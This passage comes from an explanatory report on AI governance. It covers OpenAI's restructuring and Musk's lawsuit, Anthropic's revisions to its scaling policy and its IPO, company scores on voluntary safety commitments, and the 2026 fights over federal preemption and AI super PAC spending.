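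The episode was also a poor test of what such a board can do, because the directors never showed the staff their evidence. A board with a documented case and a successor ready might have kept more employees. It might also have needed Microsoft's agreement in advance, which would have given Microsoft the influence that OpenAI's structure was meant to prevent.

### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

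In December 2024 OpenAI proposed making its nonprofit a large shareholder without control of the company. It first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed the restructuring that October. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors and received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%.

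OpenAI removed the profit cap, so an early investor whose stake pays $5 billion now keeps all of it. The foundation gains if the company does moderately well, because it shares in the company's whole value instead of waiting for investors to reach their caps. It gives up the most if profits are extremely large, which is the case OpenAI designed the cap for. Part of that loss is offset by the foundation's right to extra shares if the company's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years.

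OpenAI was not penalized for dropping the cap, but it had to negotiate with the two attorneys general. They obtained commitments that a safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model, and that directors will consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. These terms are more specific than a duty to humanity, and the attorneys general can enforce them. However, when the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee.

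Elon Musk tried to undo the restructuring in court. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity". He wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so the harm had to have occurred after August 2021 for the first claim and after August 2022 for the second, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). He said he would appeal.

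The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. OpenAI's lawyers argued that no binding agreement required it to remain purely a nonprofit, and that advanced AI needed far more money than a charity could raise, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). Musk was an awkward defender of the charity because he had proposed in 2018 taking control of OpenAI or merging it into Tesla, and he now owns a competitor.

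Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for promises about the distant future. OpenAI moved away from its original form in steps, over more than six years. A donor who sues after the first step can show little harm, but by the last step the deadline for suing may have passed.

A precise promise can also fail because nobody outside the company can check it. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured to aligning superintelligence. People familiar with the work told reporters in 2024 that the team never received anything close to that. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team. The public cannot measure how a company divides its computing power among its researchers, and OpenAI had discouraged former employees from speaking up by asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned.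 It dropped the practice in May 2024, after journalists exposed it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. As models became more capable, the company would have to protect them better against theft and misuse. It pledged to pause training or "delay the deployment of new models" if the models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called this pledge perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

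One trigger for the third level of safeguards was fairly clear. It applied if a model succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks, chosen to show early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own. The other trigger, that access to the model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, left a lot to Anthropic's judgment.

The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. To reach the third level, the company built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it has run them on its most capable models since May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version. But Anthropic also adjusted the rules. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and then lengthened the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. In May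 2025, about a week before it switched on the third level's safeguards, it narrowed the security standard so that the company no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders. Each change was small and public, and outsiders could compare the wording of two versions, but they knew about the late tests only because Anthropic reported them.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pledge. The table follows it through three versions.

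| Version | When Anthropic would stop | If a rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever its safeguards fall behind its models' abilities | No excuse, except in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It will not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | It may lower its safeguards if a rival reaches the same danger level without equivalent ones |
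| 3.0, February 2026 | If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its close rivals have shown strong safety measures and it has not matched them | No promise to stop |

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if Anthropic stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. MIRI makes a similar argument about the limits of what a sincere company can do.

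Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons when it announced the new version. First, the triggers were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily show that they were safe, but the tests did not prove them dangerous either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a trial ends, developers have released more powerful models. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, the highest levels might require protection that no company can provide alone. The research organisation RAND has judged that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

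Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold, because such a finding would have led to very expensive safeguards or a pause. Much could depend on a judgment call, as the company's own statements show. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one.

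In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. In these reports it must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, including the risks from some models it uses only internally. It requires an outside review only if a model is highly capable and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report.

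Williams and Freund, writing for the research centre GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to favour it on balance. They describe three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, which it says would have lost it its influence. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception for careless rivals, which would have tempted it to understate the danger. Or it could admit that it would not pause alone. They prefer the third option because a promise the company would not keep misleads people who rely on it. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old rules.

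They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the retreat without copying the reports. They add that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi is harsher, saying Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and relies instead on arguments it finds reasonable.

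The remaining promises have a large gap. If Anthropic and two rivals were within a few months of each other and one rival was reckless, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply, because it would have no clear lead and its rivals would not all be safe. The reckless rival would therefore help determine how fast Anthropic moves. Anthropic describes this same situation to justify the change.

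Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that the policy does not prevent it from pausing voluntarily, and that summer it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A voluntary pause may be as useful as one that a pledge requires, but nobody outside the company can count on it beforehand.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the stock market

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it gave partial control of its board to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trustees can elect and remove a majority of the directors, who can replace the chief executive.

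Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause. It raised more than $107 billion, including private sales of shares to companies such as Google and Microsoft, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At the opening price the company was worth $2.01 trillion, the largest debut on record.

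The new shareholders have little formal power. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and is held by a company belonging to the seven founders. If fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share lapses. Until then, outside investors cannot take over Anthropic or outvote its founders on those matters, and they do not choose most of the board.

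The arrangement protects Anthropic's leaders from investors who would put profit ahead of safety, but it protects the public from those leaders only if the trustees are willing to act against them. The trustees will not run day-to-day operations, so to stop a dangerous release they might have to replace directors and hope that the new ones prevailed. They would then face the same difficulty as OpenAI's board in 2023, because Anthropic's staff can leave too. They should at least be better informed than that board was. Since April 2026 the policy has required Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly. It has also let them ask for an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers.

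Anthropic's stock market listing makes restraint more expensive. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so a pause that lowered its share price by 5% would cost shareholders, including the founders and many employees, almost $90 billion. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) predicts that the new pressure for profits will test the company's commitment to humanity's benefit, and notes that Anthropic is unprofitable and needs large amounts of cash for computing.

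Going public also creates new ways to hold the company to its word. A listed company that misleads investors about its safety practices risks lawsuits and action by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Because Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, its shareholders can also sue if its directors fail to balance profit against its public purpose. At a private company the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares, but at a listed one $2 million worth is enough, which a few wealthy supporters of Anthropic's mission could buy. Winning such a suit would be much harder than qualifying to bring it, because courts defer to directors who make an informed decision without a personal interest in it. Someone who was harmed by Anthropic's models but owned no shares could not bring such a suit.

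### What happened to the White House commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual structures, so they are weak evidence about the wider industry. In 2023 and 2024 the White House obtained the same eight voluntary commitments from 16 companies, which allows a broader comparison. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has people attack its models to find weaknesses and whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each company on every question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

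The companies scored 53% on average. The table shows eight of the 16 companies, with their scores on three of the commitments. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

| Company | All 30 questions | Testing by simulated attack | Protecting model weights | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 67% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
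| Google | 77% | 67% | 33% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 67% | 71% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 33% | 86% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 0% | 71% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 67% | 0% | 86% |
| Apple | 13% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of the 16 did not make such models and mostly received the points automatically. They scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give that average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because they give the software company Palantir no marks in the first and full marks in the second. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

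These scores measure what companies disclose more than what they do. A company that guards its models well but doesn't say so, possibly for good security reasons, gets a zero, while one that publishes an impressive description of safeguards it barely uses gets full marks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores miss undisclosed safeguards. They also gave credit for any real step, even when the company had done something else that undermined it. OpenAI, for example, received the point for advancing safety research although it had disbanded its superintelligence alignment team in 2024. The scores also can't show whether the promises caused the behaviour, since companies may already have been doing much of it.

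Many of the commitments were also so vague that no one could tell whether a company had broken them. Companies promised, for example, to work on "protecting children", without saying what would count as doing so. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments ask for precise promises, tailor them to each kind of company, and have companies report publicly, perhaps after six months, on what they did to keep them. This advice would also apply to the voluntary accord six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

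### Grades from a campaigning institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and relies more on judgment. A panel of experts grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling superintelligence. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first of nine companies with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

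Anthropic could come first in the year it dropped its pledge because the index combines many practices into one grade, and because the competition was weak. The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. For the December 2025 edition, reviewers used public documents and a survey that only five of eight companies answered, according to Fortune (2025). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs. The institute also campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, so critics may suspect it of grading harshly. Its finding about the pause commitments is easier to trust than its grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy.

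### How the four positions read the record

Doomers think the record confirms that good intentions are not enough. Anthropic itself now says that it cannot promise to stop while careless rivals continue. MIRI concludes from this that governments must stop everyone, whereas Anthropic concludes that it should stay in the race and make its own models as safe as it can. The early years of the policy are some evidence for Anthropic's view, since it built real safeguards and other companies followed. But Anthropic could adopt those safeguards without falling behind its rivals, and its dispute with MIRI is about safeguards that would set it back.

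Accelerationists can read November 2023 as a warning about boards that don't answer to customers or investors. Four board members nearly destroyed a company worth $86 billion without explaining why, and staff and investors reversed their decision within days. This criticism of the board is fair, but the staff and investors all stood to gain from the company's growth, so we can't infer much from their success about whether anyone would protect bystanders. Anthropic's stock market debut raises a similar doubt. Investors either placed little value on its pledge to pause or had never believed it, and either way they gave Anthropic little reason to keep the pledge.

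Transhumanists may find the new policy closer to their views than the old one. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead closely resembles the late pause that Bostrom recommends. If the leader's advantage is as small as he thinks, the promise would delay development by a few months at most.

Advocates of regulation can point out that OpenAI made its biggest concessions when two attorneys general had the power to block its plans. Anthropic dropped its pledge less than two months after California's SB 53 came into force, and the law, which lets companies rewrite their own frameworks, did not prevent it. Anthropic had also made its best-known promise in a separate document from the one it keeps to meet its legal duties.

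Anthropic's defenders reply that revising a pledge when the facts change is not bad faith. They argue that nobody in 2023 knew how ambiguous the tests would be, and that a company following an outdated rule could make the world less safe. Anthropic also said in the first version that it would keep updating the policy. This is a good defence of changing the thresholds, but a weaker one of withdrawing the promise to pause, because competition was not a new fact and the promise was meant to hold despite it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, and it gave avoiding a "race to the bottom" as the reason.

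Anthropic explained the change openly, and says it made the change before it reached the levels where the old rules would have been hardest to follow. Both are signs of good faith. Outsiders would find the next revision easier to accept if somebody other than the company had to agree to it. Under the February 2026 version, the board approves changes to the policy and only has to consult the Trust.

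## The fight over federal preemption and the 2026 elections

Congress could override the California, New York and Illinois laws, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption. Since 2025 the Trump administration and much of the AI industry have sought a federal law that would preempt state AI laws. In 2026 two political networks, both funded largely by people and companies in technology, fought over the question in the congressional elections.

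### Ceilings and floors

A federal rule can be a ceiling, meaning states may not demand more than it does, or a floor, meaning they may. Federal rules for many medical devices are a ceiling, so a state cannot add its own safety requirements to those of the Food and Drug Administration. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and about 30 states set a higher minimum.

A federal floor does little for people who want a single national rule. Suppose Congress gave AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as California does. If that rule were a floor, the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois would survive, and a company operating nationwide would still have to meet them. A ceiling would override those shorter deadlines.

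Congress can also forbid states to regulate without adopting any rule of its own. The first proposal would have done this.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who wanted to protect her state's law against imitating musicians' voices. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. But few senators would defend a moratorium that offered nothing in place of the state laws.

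President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to put pressure on states over their AI laws, which a president cannot repeal by order. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws, and the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected, and by June the administration's campaign had stalled in the courts.

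The administration also put pressure on individual legislators. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, had proposed HB 286, which would have made frontier developers publish plans for managing severe risks and protecting children. In a February 2026 letter, the White House opposed the bill and said amendments could not fix it. The bill did not pass. The White House's opposition seemed inconsistent with the executive order, which had asked for a federal law that left child safety to the states. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Fiefia kept defending his position in public and won his contest for a state Senate seat in June. His case shows that Republicans also disagree about preemption.

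In March the White House recommended, in a framework for Congress, that federal law override state rules on AI development and other state AI laws it considered too burdensome. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children. The White House also opposed creating a new federal AI regulator.

In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies that make or use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed the law, and in May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower one. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when software influences such a decision and to explain unfavourable results. Trump's order had criticised the original law by name, but he was not the only one pressing for changes. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had asked for revisions on the day he signed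 it, and businesses had lobbied for them since.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious attempt to pair preemption with federal duties. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They later split it up, and on 23 July introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. States would keep their rules on how people use AI and their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

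In some respects the June draft was stricter than the state laws it would have replaced. It required an outside audit every six months, while Illinois requires one every year. It also allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a company that ignored a duty for 30 days could owe $30 million. The states' fines are at most $1 million for a first violation. Broadband Breakfast notes that the audits and the limits on states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

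The draft still met strong opposition. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, objected to any attempt to "tie the hands of states". Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. Two software industry associations supported it. An AI-safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

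After the November elections, Trahan began to change the bill. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one, making the federal law a minimum standard instead of a maximum. It would also require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

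| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal duties in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws on AI, for ten years | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, and others it considers too burdensome | Few, and no new regulator |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on how developers build models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and outside review |
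| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | The same, plus more incident reporting and audits of recursive self-improvement |

### One national rule or many state laws

The best argument for a ceiling is democratic accountability. Because a company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, it tends to follow the strictest state's rules nationwide. California's legislators then decide what Texans can use, though Texans can't vote them out, whereas voters in both states elect Congress. The federal government also has expertise that states lack. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and only federal agencies have the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

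Supporters of preemption usually emphasize the cost of conflicting rules more. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned against falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. This is a fairly weak objection to the frontier laws, because only three states have them, their wording is similar, and their main duties fall on the largest developers. It is a better objection to laws like Colorado's, which apply to many ordinary employers and lenders. But the Obernolte-Trahan draft would override state laws on the development of AI and leave laws on its use alone, so most of the patchwork would remain. The draft would mostly help the companies that can best afford lawyers, although it would also override some laws that apply to small developers, such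 as a California law on disclosing training data.

The main argument for state laws is that states have passed some and Congress hasn't. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability". States can also learn from one another, as Illinois did when it added the outside audits that California had dropped. Accelerationists say that a society learns more from many competing experiments than from one central plan, and this is equally true of legislatures. Their best reply is that a state's law affects the rest of the country if every developer has to obey it.

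The choice between a federal floor and a federal ceiling depends partly on how quickly the rules will need to change. If a new danger appears in 2028, a single state can pass a law within months. Raising a federal ceiling would normally take a majority of the House, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature. The same obstacles would protect a good federal law from repeal, so someone who thinks Congress can get the rules roughly right the first time has reason to prefer a ceiling. Someone who expects to learn a lot in the next few years should prefer a floor, or at least an early expiry date. The three-year limit in the June draft is a reasonable compromise, although AI can change a lot in three years.

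### Two networks of political money

Both sides also tried to influence who would sit in Congress, mainly through super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Fortune (2025) also named the AI company Perplexity and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway as early supporters. The network wants one light federal framework that overrides stricter state laws. It has an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Citation Needed's *Leading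 the Future* describes the network as an explicit copy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, with which it shares a strategist.

Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Carson co-founded Public First, which supports candidates of both parties who want stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic bars the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. That condition limits Anthropic's influence less than it seems to. If a group has budgeted $20 million of its own for public education and then receives a $20 million gift for that purpose, it can spend its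 own money on elections instead.

Voters often could not tell from the ads that a race had anything to do with AI. Before the Illinois primaries in March 2026, AI and cryptocurrency groups ran ads that seldom mentioned either industry and instead promised to fight the Trump administration, according to Fortune (2026). Think Big was one of the groups active there, although the Brockmans, who help fund it, gave most of their political money to Republican campaigns.

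### The Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reported that the network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, accused him of promoting "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would handicap the whole country's AI industry. Leading the Future eventually spent more than $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and other groups that favour AI safety brought the total to $19 million.

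Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, another state legislator who had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher won 39% of the vote. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies behind the money that he would not take his cues from either of them, according to Fortune (2026).

Leading the Future had opposed Bores, and he lost, but the winner was not its ally. It isn't clear that the money decided the race, since Bores had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, argued that the attacks provoked a backlash that brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. One could also argue that $8 million of criticism easily explains so small a gap, and one race can't settle the question. But a state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that sponsoring it might bring millions of dollars in attack ads, and Leading the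 Future may value that deterrent more than the seat.

The victory also came with a loss of support. Many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman backed out of another planned gift of $25 million. Conway, the only Democrat the network had named among its donors, said in October that he would not give again. That month Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why the spending totals differ

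News reports gave very different totals for AI money in the campaign. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates had, by their own account, raised more than $140 million. In late September, Scripps News put the super PAC's own funds at $125 million. An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) and updated in mid-July gave a much lower figure, $43.3 million, because it counted only what AI super PACs had already spent on congressional races. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted donations from companies and individuals on both sides, including gifts to nonprofits that need not name their donors. After the election, NDTV Profit reported what each network had spent.

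| Total | What it counts | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Over $140 million | Money raised by Leading the Future and its affiliates, by their own account | Axios, April |
| $43.3 million | Spending by AI super PACs on congressional races so far | WYSU, July |
| $125 million | Money raised by the Leading the Future super PAC | Scripps News, September |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits on both sides | Campaign Legal Center, September |
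| $50.7 million | Spending by the two networks in primaries | Sledge, October |
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan, November |
| At least $54 million and over $63 million | Spending by Leading the Future and by Public First | NDTV Profit, November |

The last two rows look inconsistent because $54 million and $63 million add up to $117 million, not $79 million. The $79 million covers only federal seats, while Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on the race for governor of Florida. The $63 million is Public First's own figure and may include work by its nonprofit. The $79 million is the safest total for comparing the two sides' influence on Congress, since it comes from one tracker that uses one method.

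### Forty-one winners out of 48

By NDTV Profit's count, Leading the Future, the network that wanted lighter rules, did much better than Public First. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won (85%), with two races still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won (59%).

But a group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. A spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

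Molly White, an independent writer who tracks technology money in politics, has not published a similar count for Leading the Future alone. For the general election, she counts a race as competitive if the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster, rated it a toss-up or as leaning to one party in late October. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists twelve such races that had a result by the morning after the election. The side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the twelve. Three of the twelve races involved only cryptocurrency money, and the table shows the AI groups in the remaining nine races.

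| Race | AI group and what it did | Did its side win? |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's network backed Darline Graham (R) with about $4.1 million | No |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future backed Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, a group of workers and activists, opposed her in the general election | No for Leading the Future; yes for Guardrails Alliance |
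| Colorado, 8th District | Public First opposed Gabe Evans (R) | Yes |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First backed Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Yes |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First backed Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | No |
| Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed the Republicans | No, in all four |

Leading the Future lost both of its races on this list, while Public First won two of three. Leading the Future's candidate in Montana's 1st District, Aaron Flint, also lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. White had listed that race as too close to call, so the network lost all three of its competitive races. A looser definition of "competitive" would include a win. The network backed the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won in a Florida district that Miller, Dahlkamp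 and Wendler call "hotly contested" in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, and 41 of them won. None of the 41 was Graham, Buckhout or Flint. If each of the other 45 candidates had a 90% chance of winning before the network spent anything, about 40 or 41 would be expected to win without its help. The 90% is an assumption, but it shows why winning 41 of 48 races is not evidence that the money changed a result.

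The close races are also poor evidence that voters rejected the network's views on AI. All three of its losing candidates were Republicans, as was Public First's losing candidate in Alabama, in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere. As The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out, the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The one result that party loyalty can't explain is in Los Angeles, where Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a sitting Democrat, and he lost to a challenger it supported. That suggests AI money can matter in a safe seat, though it is only one race.

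### How each side reads the results

Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". He can point to two candidates who won House seats with Public First's support: Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original AI law. Bores said that allying with the worst parts of the AI industry had become "kryptonite for a campaign", and exit polls gave his claim some support.

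Leading the Future can answer that general elections were never its main concern. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that it spent $27.4 million on primaries because it thought money went further there in making candidates known and shaping their views on AI. This strategy is sensible, since the primary is the real contest in a safe district, and it makes White's count of competitive general elections an incomplete test of the network's success. But the network also seems to have changed its plans. Sledge found a few days before the election that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and campaign finance experts told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

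Others deny that AI had much effect on the elections. The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) cites a survey in which AI and data centres ranked nineteenth among the issues voters cared about, and an industry advocate's finding that Democratic candidates for governor did better if they did not support banning data centres. That finding may reflect where the candidates ran, since Democrats in conservative states had more reason to avoid supporting a ban and also had more Republican votes to gain in 2026.

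A donor to a safe candidate may be seeking access rather than trying to win a seat, but the candidates the network supported have only sometimes agreed with it. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support from Think Big, wants a federal law that preserves "American innovation and competitiveness", which is close to the network's position. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its biggest beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids". Byron Donalds was elected governor of Florida after the network spent more than $2 million on ads for him, then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

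The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". If the network only wants to stop a strict federal law, 41 senators are enough. But a federal law to override the state laws would also need 60 votes.

### Whose money deserves suspicion

Each side tells voters to distrust the other because of who funds it. Public First describes its opponent as the AI industry fighting regulation. David Sacks has long accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, reports that he was still warning about capture by the top AI companies the day after the election.

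Both descriptions of the donors are accurate. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI companies, which would spend less on compliance if Congress overrode the state laws. Anthropic already does most of what those laws require, so complying costs it less than it would cost a rival that has never published a serious safety plan. But Leading the Future's donors want to remove duties from companies they own, while Anthropic is funding a campaign to keep duties that also bind Anthropic. That makes Anthropic's sincerity a little easier to believe, though a company that expected the rules to hurt its competitors more would do the same.

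Accelerationists expect competition to keep companies honest, and in this election it did to some extent, because each network had the money and the motive to expose the other's donors. But the competition was between two parts of the same industry, and NDTV Profit describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". People who wanted to halt superintelligence or stop data centres had no network of similar size. Guardrails Alliance, the closest equivalent, spent a few million dollars, while a third group, allied with the White House, had pledged $100 million, according to The Nation's *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing*.

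Voters can judge the bills without deciding which donors are sincere. They can read the FRONTIER Act to see whether New York's deadline survives, regardless of who funded the campaigns of the lawmakers voting on it. It is much harder for them to judge a candidate whose ads never mention AI.

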